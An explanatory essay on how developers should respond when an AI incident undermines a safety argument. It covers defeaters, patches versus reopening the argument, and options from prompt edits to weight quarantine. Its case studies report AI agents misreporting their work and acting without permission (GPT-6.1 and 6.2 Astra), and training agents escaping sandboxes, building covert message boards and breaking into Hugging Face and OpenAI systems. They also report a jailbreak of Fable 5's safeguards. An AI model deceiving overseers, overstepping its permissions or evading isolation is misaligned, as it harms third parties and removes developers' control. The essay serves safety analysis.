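# Patching the symptom or reopening the safety argument after an AI incident

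## What is a safety argument, and how can an incident undermine it?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, nearly causes it, or behaves in a way its developer had said it would not. The obvious response is to stop the behaviour by retraining the system, filtering its output, or switching it off until one of those fixes is in place. Sometimes that is enough. But the developer released the system because it had reasons to think the system was safe enough, and nobody who relied on those reasons expected the incident. Stopping the behaviour does not establish whether those reasons still hold.

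Together, such reasons form a safety argument: the claims, reasoning and evidence on which a developer judges a system safe enough for a stated use. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and the top claim is the one at the head of the argument. A ground supports a claim and can be evidence, such as a test result, or an assumption, which the developer takes to be true without having checked it. Steps of reasoning connect the grounds to the claims. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, add that people have to judge the evidence, assumptions and reasoning before anyone accepts the top claim, and that they are prone to confirmation bias when they do.

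### Where safety cases come from

A safety case is a safety argument written out in structured form. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The system is presumed unsafe, and the developer has to overturn that presumption with an argument about outcomes, not just a list of good practices it followed. The safety case also has to state its scope, meaning the conditions under which it holds, including its assumptions. In the paper's sketch, a developer allows for one year of improvement from better prompting and tooling, and has to prepare a new case once the system exceeds that margin.

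The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Developers in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave developers little reason to examine their own systems comprehensively, and safety cases developed as the alternative. They have since spread to defence, aerospace and autonomous vehicles. Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers in those industries start the case when development starts and keep revising it until they decommission the system.

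Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective and critics think they give a false sense of assurance, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that is a bureaucratic exercise and rubber-stamps a decision somebody has already made.

### An example: the chatbot and self-harm

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose chatbot for consumers, and its top claim is that the chatbot does not encourage self-harm in ordinary use. The company has three grounds (the example and all its numbers are invented):

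- Test results. Staff and clinicians wrote 2,000 conversations in which a user mentions self-harm, each about ten messages long. The chatbot encouraged self-harm in none of them.
- A classifier. A second, smaller model reads every reply before the user sees it and blocks those it scores as encouraging self-harm. In a trial it caught 98 of every 100 such replies.
- An assumption. People use the chatbot for short exchanges, much like the ones in the tests.

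"Does not" cannot quite mean never, so the company needs to set a limit, say fewer than one encouraging reply per 10,000 conversations in which a user mentions self-harm. Even with zero failures in 2,000 tests, the failure rate may not be zero. The usual rule of thumb, three divided by the number of tests, puts it below 0.15% with 95% confidence. The classifier lets through 2% of what reaches it. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.003%, or three in 100,000, which is well within the limit.

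That multiplication is the inference, the step from evidence to claim. It depends on the assumption that real conversations resemble the test conversations. It also depends on the classifier's misses being unrelated to the chatbot's lapses. If the subtle replies the chatbot gets wrong are the same ones the classifier cannot detect, the classifier adds almost no protection, and the true rate could be as high as 0.15%, fifteen times the limit.

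In the incident, a man talks to the chatbot most nights for a month, in a single conversation that grows to several hundred messages. Near the end, the chatbot agrees with him that hurting himself would be a reasonable way to cope. His sister finds the conversation and sends it to the company.

### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a fact that gives reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, names each kind and illustrates them with a software example. The claim is that a program is acceptably reliable, and the evidence is that an automatic scan of its code found no errors. If the code does contain errors of the sort a scan can find, that is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the claim false. If the engineers used the tool wrongly or scanned only part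 of the code, that is an undermining defeater, a reason to distrust the clean result. If the program has timing errors or a mistaken specification, which this type of scan can't detect, that is an undercutting defeater, because the clean result can be accurate without showing that the program is reliable. Prakken, in *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, reaches the same three kinds from the formal theory of argument, where one can attack a conclusion, a premise or an inference.

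In the chatbot example, the conversation the sister sent in looks like a plain rebuttal. Here is the chatbot, in ordinary use, encouraging self-harm. If the company had told the public that this never happens, one case is enough to make the statement false. Against the numerical claim it is less clear. A million conversations that mention self-harm could, by the company's own arithmetic, contain up to thirty bad replies, and the limit it set allows just under a hundred. One report contradicts neither figure. (The company might also try to say that a month of nightly conversation is not "ordinary use". That would be more convincing if it had said so beforehand.)

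It takes investigation to find that a safety argument has been undermined. Suppose the company goes back to its 2,000 tests and finds that another model had graded the replies. Clinicians reread 200 of them and mark six as encouraging self-harm, all of which the grader had passed. The real failure rate in the tests was then nearer 3% than zero, and even with the classifier working as measured, about six conversations in 10,000 would end badly, which is six times the limit. The evidence was already wrong before the man opened the app.

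Suppose instead that the clinicians agree with every grade and the classifier still catches 98 in 100, so the evidence is sound. But the tests stopped at ten messages, and the man's conversation ran to hundreds. The inference fails because it assumed that good results on short conversations would carry over to long ones, and that assumption was false. This is undercutting, and it is the most awkward of the three for a developer because every document in the file is accurate. The top claim may still be true, perhaps because long conversations are rare enough, but the company no longer has a good reason to believe it.

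Incidents that involve no AI can also undermine a step in a published safety argument. Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. One step in the argument holds that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm, along with some awareness of its own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports how six outside reviewers assessed that step after working on the case one day a week for three months. They point to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and to the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after an erroneous deployment sent millions of orders to market in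 45 minutes. Nobody was hiding anything in either case, and if a single accepted change can do that much damage, poor scores on a stealth test are weaker evidence of safety than the argument needs.

The terminology is not settled. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for one influential method of writing assurance cases, counts only two kinds of defeat and uses "undercutting" for evidence too weak to justify the confidence placed in it. A false assumption is also hard to classify, because it is both a ground and a condition of the inference. The choice of label matters little as long as someone looks beyond the rebuttal, which is the only one of the three kinds of defeat that arrives with the complaint.

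### Patching and reopening

A symptom patch is a change that stops the reported behaviour without testing why the safety argument failed to predict it. In the example, the company could add a line to the standing instructions that precede every conversation, telling the chatbot never to describe self-harm as a way of coping. It could also train the classifier on the man's conversation and a few hundred variations. The chatbot might then offer a helpline number when engineers replay the conversation, and pass all 2,000 tests when they rerun them.

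This patch is worth making the same day. But the tests are still ten messages long, and the safety argument still relies on the false assumption that conversations are short. Whatever made the chatbot more agreeable after several hundred messages is still there, and the next person may express the same thought in words that neither the new instruction nor the classifier covers. Worse, the company now has new passing results, so its argument looks better supported than it did before the incident.

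The patch has also changed the system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that any modification, from retraining to a new tool, can alter the risks and so invalidate earlier evidence. The 98-in-100 figure came from a trial of the old classifier, and developers would have to repeat that trial to learn whether the new one does better or worse.

Reopening the argument means finding which claims and grounds the incident undermines, and then repairing, narrowing or withdrawing them. The chatbot company could repair the broken ground by measuring how long real conversations run, writing tests of that length and fixing what they turn up. It could narrow the claim to conversations of up to fifty messages, test at that length, and end conversations there. Or it could withdraw the claim, and with it the feature, until it has something better to say. (How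 to carry out such a revision, and what else a developer can do in the meantime, are subjects of their own.)

Reopening a safety argument does not always lead to a change. Goodenough lists the possible responses to evidence that contradicts a claim: fix the system, restrict the claim, show that the report was mistaken, or accept the evidence and have less confidence in the claim. He also allows for leaving the argument unchanged if the new evidence fits a doubt that its makers had already recorded but not eliminated. If the chatbot company had tested long conversations, found a small failure rate and openly accepted it, the man's case might be one of the failures it had expected. The harm would be just as bad, and the company might still decide that it had accepted too high a rate, but it would already have accounted for such failures in its reasoning.

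*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets a stricter standard for the time in between. The case is incomplete, and its top claim unsupported, until the developer has dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Read literally, this means the chatbot company cannot make its top claim from the day the sister's message arrives until it has dealt with the doubt the message raises. Few companies would run a product that way. The paper also recognises that defeaters will turn up after release, and proposes a way to rank them so that the most significant come first.

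### The same contrast in quality management

Factories and laboratories have had words for this for a long time. ISO 9000 is the vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization publishes for quality management, and its term for any failure to meet a requirement is a nonconformity. The 2015 edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued as *IS/ISO 9000 : 2015* (2015), defines a correction as an "action to eliminate a detected nonconformity" and a corrective action as an "action to eliminate the cause of a nonconformity and to prevent recurrence". (A fifth edition, ISO's *Quality management* (2026), replaced it in May 2026 and modified some of the definitions, so the wording quoted is the older one.)

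*Cause Analysis and Corrective Action*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes correction as the immediate step, which organisations often take without considering the cause. It can stop the problem from continuing during the analysis. Under the standard, correction can come before, alongside or after the corrective action. The mistake is to assume that correction alone finishes the job.

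A symptom patch is a correction, and reopening the argument corresponds to corrective action. One complication is that an incident usually has more than one cause. ANSI recommends the "five whys", in which investigators keep asking why until they reach something they can change. In this case, the chatbot encouraged the man because it had drifted into agreeing with him over several hundred messages. The company didn't know that the chatbot drifts because its tests stop at ten messages, and they stop there because somebody assumed that conversations are short. If the company stops at the first answer and trains the drift away, it has removed a cause, which goes well beyond patching the symptom. But its tests will still miss the next fault that appears only in long conversations.

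### When nobody has written the argument down

Many deployed AI systems have no written safety argument. Large developers do have safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing severe risks. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in theirs, and that the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024. But a framework covers all of a developer's most advanced systems, while a safety case covers one, and Buhl and colleagues point out that someone still has to explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable. The frameworks also deal mainly with catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers catastrophic risks as defined by California law and systemic risks as defined by EU law. Most such documents probably don't cover a claim about how a chatbot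 talks to one unhappy man.

Reviewers found the Gemini safety case unusually explicit for a public AI safety justification, but they could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used it in deciding to release the model. It may have been a research exercise.

Someone usually has to reconstruct the safety argument before anyone can reopen it. They start with what the developer had at release, such as test reports, launch approvals and the model card (the summary that developers publish alongside a model), and ask what must have been true for those results to justify going ahead. The chatbot company may never have written down its assumption that conversations are short, which is implicit in ending every test at the tenth message. Reviewers can easily be tempted to reconstruct an argument that the incident doesn't undermine. Bloomfield and colleagues worry about confirmation bias in ordinary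 reviews, and it must be stronger when reviewers are judging their own launch decision. Relying on documents that predate the incident helps somewhat.

This is easier when the argument has been written down in advance. The reviewers of the Gemini case wanted it to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it, because the case depends on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which Google DeepMind has commercial reasons to build. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording doubts about a safety case. The form also includes the underlying assumptions, so that reviewers can call for a reassessment when the context changes. If the chatbot company had kept such a record, a rise in average conversation length would have been reason enough to reassess its argument, some time before the man's sister wrote in.

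## What can a developer do once an incident has happened?

On the day the sister's message arrives, the chatbot company can do anything from adding a sentence to the chatbot's standing instructions (usually called the system prompt) to deleting the model. These options act on different parts of the system. A language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. A company that runs the model as a service adds other components around the weights: the system prompt, classifiers that check what goes in and what comes out, tools such as web search, and accounts that determine who may use the service and how much. The company can change most of these in an afternoon. Changing the weights takes longer and can alter the behaviour of the whole system.

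### An early list

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) drew up an early list of options, having found very little public work on what to do after a release goes wrong. They borrowed from cybersecurity, where companies have dedicated incident teams, and sorted the options into five groups: restricting particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing capabilities or features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. They wanted a wide range because customers come to depend on a model, so a developer who can only shut it down or do nothing will put off acting.

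They also described a process for using the list. Before any incident, the developer decides what will trigger a restriction, who can order it, and what customers will fall back on. It then monitors the model, applies the restriction when a trigger occurs, and restores service only after a recovery stage that includes root-cause analysis. In one of their invented scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and users discover that this makes automated agents built on the model practical. Some users then use agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services, and keeps the limit in place for several months while tracking down the culprits.

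The list is still fairly useful, but it has some gaps. It has no entry for editing the system prompt, and it mentions rollback only in passing, under shutdown. It also separates some measures that developers now combine. For instance, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high risk, which builds a restriction on users into the weights. The biggest gap is that O'Brien and colleagues wrote about models already on the market, whereas several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened inside the companies, during training and testing. A current list therefore needs to include stopping training and locking the weights away.

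### Nine options, from lightest to heaviest

A system-prompt edit can change a model's behavior without retraining because the model receives the prompt as text before any user message. But the new sentence is only one part of the text the model is given, and it may well have less influence after several hundred messages than after ten. The edit may therefore be less effective against failures that appear late in a conversation.

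The developer can choose how strict a classifier is. A stricter setting misses fewer harmful replies but blocks more harmless ones. The developer can also train the model further by collecting examples of the reported behaviour, pairing them with better replies, and adjusting the weights until the better replies become more likely. O'Brien and colleagues caution that the usual method, which trains on human ratings, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying capability. Training on one behaviour can also change others, because every reply comes from the same weights.

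Limiting the number of users or the rate of requests reduces the number of attempts, but does not make a bad reply less likely on any given attempt. This helps against a disinformation campaign, which needs many replies, but does little to stop someone who needs only one working recipe for a pathogen.

Removing a feature can make a false assumption in the safety argument true, which the lighter options can't do. Two of the restrictions on the 2023 list are shortening the stretch of text a model can take into account and resetting a session after a set number of messages. If the chatbot company ends every conversation at message ten, its assumption that conversations are short becomes true. Users will hate the limit, and a man who starts a new conversation every ten messages may still get around it. Even so, this crude measure directly addresses the assumption that failed, unlike the new classifier,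 which only looks cleverer.

A developer can roll back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, if it can still run that version and the version does not have the same fault. It can also suspend all access to the model or withdraw it permanently. To quarantine the weights, the developer moves them to storage where nobody, including its own staff and automated systems, can run them without special approval.

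The table compares the options for a model the developer hosts itself. The times are rough and cover only the change, without the testing that should go with it.

| Option | What it changes | Time to act | Can the developer undo it? | Cost to users | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt edit | The standing instructions | Minutes to hours | Yes, at once | Usually slight, though a new line can distort unrelated replies | The weights, and any wording the new line does not cover |
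| Input or output classifier | A filter around the model | Hours for a simple rule, days to weeks for a trained filter | Yes | Refusals of harmless requests | The model's tendency to misbehave, and whatever the filter misses |
| Further training | The weights | Days to weeks | Yes, if it kept the old weights | Unexpected changes in other behaviour | The tests that missed the fault |
| Limits on users or rates | Who has access, and how much | Minutes to hours | Yes | Slower or lost service, often for people who did nothing wrong | The behaviour itself, for everyone who still has access |
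| Removal of a feature or tool | What the model can do or reach | Hours to days | Yes | Loss of any work that relied on the feature | The same fault reached by another route |
| Rollback | The version in service | Hours to days | Yes | Loss of the newer version's improvements | Faults that both versions share |
| Suspension | All outside access, for a time | Hours | Yes | Loss of service with no known end date | The system itself, and the developer's internal use of it |
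| Permanent withdrawal | All outside access, for good | Hours, or months with notice | In principle, while the weights exist | A forced move to another model | Related models, and the methods that produced this one |
| Stopping training or quarantining weights | The developer's own work on the model | Minutes to hours | Yes, unless it deletes the weights | Little at first, then later releases | Models already in service |

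### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners, but put Fable 5 on general sale because it believed the classifiers and other safeguards it had added kept those abilities out of ordinary users' reach. The safety argument for the public version therefore depended heavily on the safeguards.

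Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order, an export control directive (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The government had chosen a restriction on certain users, one of the lighter options, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. O'Brien and colleagues had noted in 2023 that restrictions of this kind can require a developer to verify who its customers are.

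The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government said publicly that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identified the partner as Amazon. Amazon's researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

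The two sides disagreed about how much this mattered. Gold reports that the ban was based on the claim that the jailbreak gave Fable abilities on the level of Mythos. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. It also said that every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result, but it named the models, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

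Anthropic also argued that it had expected this kind of failure. It had said at launch that no model was likely to resist every jailbreak, and it had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small breach would expose only harmless material. In its view, Amazon's technique had got only into that margin. Goodenough's list of responses allows for this argument. But a developer who predicts "some jailbreaks" can treat almost any single report as expected, unless it has said beforehand which ones would be too serious. Anthropic began to address this after the incident, and is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores a jailbreak on four questions: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

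The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations, on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

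The suspension, one of the heaviest options in the table, ended with a new classifier, one of the lightest, plus an agreement. It is hard to say what the suspension achieved technically. Anthropic reports that government testers examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that was true of the old ones, the problem was either small or not mainly technical. The fix, like the outage, caused problems for users. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article, describes complaints within days that the model was refusing basic biology questions and had become more restricted at coding.

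### Withdrawal before release: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026. On 28 September it said it would not, because the model had fallen short of its safety standards in internal tests, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The faults were fairly mundane. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, reported that the model was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

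Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. The company had wanted a model that was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on that measure. That persistence could plausibly make a model more likely to overstep its permissions, since a model that has learned to get past obstacles may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle.

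Withdrawal disrupts little at this stage because no customer has built anything on the model. But OpenAI withdrew less than the headlines suggested. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company would keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause, and use further training to reward the right behaviour. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation.

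OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that release, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's summary that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". That is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The result shows that cancelling that version had not got rid of the problem, but because the comparison is with GPT-6, it does not show whether seven weeks of work had reduced it.

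Cancelling a release also doesn't limit what a model can do inside the company. ITPro, in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, notes that the year's rogue-agent incidents came largely from internal evaluations, and that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1. Only the measure in the last row of the table covers that risk. OpenAI had used it earlier in the year, pausing some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A developer can go further and delete the weights, but then nobody can reproduce the failure, and investigators lose their best evidence of why it happened.

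### When the weights are public

All of this assumes that the developer controls the computers on which the model runs. Some developers publish their weights, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The developer can still take down its own copy, publish a corrected version and ask websites to stop distributing the old one, but it can't change or delete the copies people already have. Rollback also fails because nobody has to install the replacement, and those who want the faulty behaviour are the least likely to do so.

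With open models, the lighter options mostly fail too. Whoever runs the model writes the system prompt and decides whether to use a classifier, so they can leave out either safeguard. Refusals trained into the weights come with the file, but its new owner can remove them with further training. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework for this reason, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" there. Honest users may well install an update, which helps somewhat with accidental faults but does little to prevent misuse.

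For an open-weight developer, then, a decision like the one OpenAI made about GPT-6.1 is the last chance to withdraw a model. The developer has to settle any doubts about the safety argument before release.

Theft or a leak puts a closed model in the same position, and it can also expose other companies' models to attack. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, somebody leaks the weights of a powerful model, and users of the leaked copy find attacks that defeat the filters on a competitor's more capable model. The competitor can't patch the holes fast enough and takes its model off the market. It decides against keeping access open for a few approved customers, because attackers with the leaked model could break into those customers' accounts.

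### What withdrawal does to the people who depend on a system

Early withdrawals were easy. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta removed its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues observed that neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it, and worried that companies would become less willing to act once their models were part of many other products. Fable 5 had also been out for only three days, but Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Steptoe, a law firm, warned other firms after the episode not to let critical work depend on a single model, since a team that has standardised on one can lose it indefinitely and without notice.

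A shutdown can break the applications that customers have built on a model, and in some industries that could cost lives. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers include the possibility of a shutdown in customer contracts, arrange fallbacks in advance, and keep access open for safety-critical users where that is safe. Anthropic had part of this in place in June, since its other models stayed available throughout. A fallback helps only if it is good enough for the job and doesn't share the fault. A developer's older models may share it, because they often come from similar data and training.

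People can also become personally dependent on a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the old model, and the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI hadn't removed GPT-4o for safety reasons, but a developer that withdrew a companionable model on safety grounds would also have attached users to consider. If the company behind the self-harm chatbot switches it off overnight, the people who lose it will include some who talk to it about hurting themselves and whom it has so far helped, or at least not harmed. Some of them will find better help, but others will find none. The company can reduce this harm by giving notice and directing people to human services, but the longer the chatbot stays on, the longer it may do to other users what it did to the man.

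### Buying time and finishing the job

A suspension can only be temporary, because the company must eventually restore the system or withdraw it. An emergency instruction in the system prompt is also temporary in practice, since the company doesn't know how well it works in long conversations. Rate limits slow the harm while somebody works on the problem. None of these measures gives the company a new reason to believe its chatbot is safe.

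Several other options can be permanent, depending on what the company does with the safety argument. A session limit can be permanent if the company narrows its safety claim to sessions of that length and checks that people aren't getting around the limit by starting new ones. A classifier or a round of training can be permanent if the company has tested it on conversations of realistic length. A rollback can be permanent if the earlier version has a sound safety argument of its own, but here it doesn't, because the company tested that version on the same ten-message conversations.

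A company that permanently withdraws a chatbot no longer has to argue that that chatbot is safe. But if the company uses the same 2,000 short tests to approve its next one, the new safety argument will rest on the same false assumption.

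## How does the harm an incident did differ from what it reveals?

A company choosing among these options will usually start with how badly somebody was hurt. That is the right place to start when deciding whom to help and how fast to act. But whether the safety argument still holds depends on how much the incident should lower the company's confidence in the argument's claims. The severity of the harm is a poor guide to this, because a terrible incident may lower that confidence very little and a harmless one may destroy it.

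The oral polio vaccine has done terrible harm that revealed almost nothing new. It contains a weakened live virus that causes paralysis roughly once in every few million doses. Health authorities knew this and accepted it because polio itself was paralysing far more children. Each case is devastating for the family, but the authorities had predicted such cases and would doubt their estimate only if the number of cases were well above it.

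An incident can also hurt nobody and still undermine a safety argument. On 12 May 2026, an OpenAI agent (a language model that works through a task by itself, using software tools) was in training on a task that depended on a file it couldn't get. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agent left a note in a shared service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The note did no damage, but OpenAI had given the agents in many of these training runs no means of communicating. The next day other agents began finding such notes, and over time they built up a message board. Any argument that relied on those agents working in isolation had lost one of its claims.

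IT Brief New Zealand describes a less clear-cut case. Another OpenAI model found some stuck processes and issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out and had no effect. How much this reveals depends on what the developer had claimed. The developer would have to give up any claim that the model doesn't take drastic shortcuts, but the incident would do less to weaken a safety argument that relied on permissions to limit the damage.

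Some incidents do little harm and reveal little. Anthropic argued that Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 was one of them, and the government disagreed. Amazon's researchers had only been testing the model, so the dispute was almost entirely about what the jailbreak revealed rather than the harm it did.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was serious both for the harm it did and for what it revealed. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of the site's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the models might have crossed into a risk category for which OpenAI's own policies were supposed to require a pause in development. That judgement was based on what the models had shown they could do, and it might well have been the same if Hugging Face had lost nothing.

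### A worked example

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 95% chance that a certain failure occurs once in 10 million conversations and a 5% chance that it occurs once in 100,000. (These numbers are also invented.) The developer releases the system, and someone sees the failure at least once in the first million conversations.

At the optimistic rate, the chance that a million conversations all go well is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 90.5%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 9.5%. At the pessimistic rate a million conversations would contain ten failures on average, and the chance of at least one is nearly 100%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines these figures with the developer's original odds:

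(0.05 × 1.00) / (0.05 × 1.00 + 0.95 × 0.095) ≈ 0.36

The developer should now give the pessimistic rate a 36% chance, up from 5%. The calculation does not include the severity of the failure, so a mildly inappropriate reply would raise the probability as much as a death would.

The calculation assumes that every failure comes to light and that every reported failure is real. It also ignores how many failures have turned up. These assumptions strongly affect the result. Suppose the developer catches every failure and has counted exactly one after the full million conversations. The pessimistic rate predicted ten, so the 5% should fall to less than 0.03%, and the developer can be a little less concerned.

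Few developers detect every failure. If users report only one failure in a hundred, the chance of a report in the first million conversations is about 0.1% at the optimistic rate and about 9.5% at the pessimistic rate. A single report then raises the probability of the pessimistic rate from 5% to about 83%. When users report so few failures, others have probably occurred besides the one reported.

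The possibility of a false report weakens the evidence. If there is an even chance of someone sending in a mistaken or invented report during those million conversations, and the developer can't tell it from a real one, the 5% rises only to about 9%. So it is worth checking early whether the report is genuine.

Severity indirectly affects what an incident reveals, because people are less likely to report mild failures. A death may reach the newspapers, while a user who gets a slightly odd answer closes the window. A report of a mild failure may therefore represent many more unreported failures than a report of a severe one.

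Severity matters more directly when the developer decides what to do. The developer should have expected about 6 failures in 10 million conversations on its original odds, and should expect about 36 on the revised odds of 36%. If such a failure could at worst produce a rude reply, the developer may decide to accept that risk. It probably shouldn't if the same fault could encourage someone to hurt themselves, even if the failure it saw was trivial.

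The calculation is also limited because it considers only two rates and treats conversations as independent of one another. In the chatbot example, the failures cluster in very long conversations, so no single rate describes them well. An incident can also reveal a possibility to which nobody had assigned any probability, and Bayes' theorem can't raise a probability that starts at zero.

Many safety claims rule out a failure entirely rather than limit its rate. For example, a single confirmed case refutes the claim that an agent cannot reach the internet from its test environment. OpenAI had its first confirmed cases of agents doing so in May.

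### What OpenAI was relying on

OpenAI measures how well its models can hack with tests such as ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to find and use a flaw in a piece of software. To see the models' full ability, it ran these tests without the classifiers, system prompts and automatic reviews that it uses in its products. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described a "highly isolated environment" in which network access was limited to installing software packages through a service the company hosted.

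With most of the other safeguards off, the safety of the tests depended heavily on that isolation. We have to infer the safety argument, but it must have gone roughly as follows. The tests could not harm anyone outside OpenAI because the agents could not reach the internet. The agents could not pool their efforts because they could not reach one another. If either barrier failed, staff would notice in time to stop the agents.

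The package service was the weak point. Many agents shared it, and it had its own internet access, which it needed to fetch software.

### From the first sightings to the break-in

By 26 May, agents in training had used the package service to get onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and several instances of the forbidden internet access. These observations were enough to refute both claims about isolation, but they did not reach the leaders who would be responsible for the response in July.

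On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before, and they kept it for more than a week.

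Late on 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it went down, and on 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident. This time responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage, and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next they fixed the weaknesses they had found and started a rebuilt version. They also told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

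The fixes seemed to hold at first, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. But agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

OpenAI later invited METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which mostly took place on 11 and 12 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

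OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible when Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems that wasn't directly related to Hugging Face. Agents had meanwhile broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they were able to read 956 secrets stored there. While investigating this, OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so, which Willison (2026) picks out as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. By the end of 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, OpenAI had connected its agents to it, and it said so publicly the next day.

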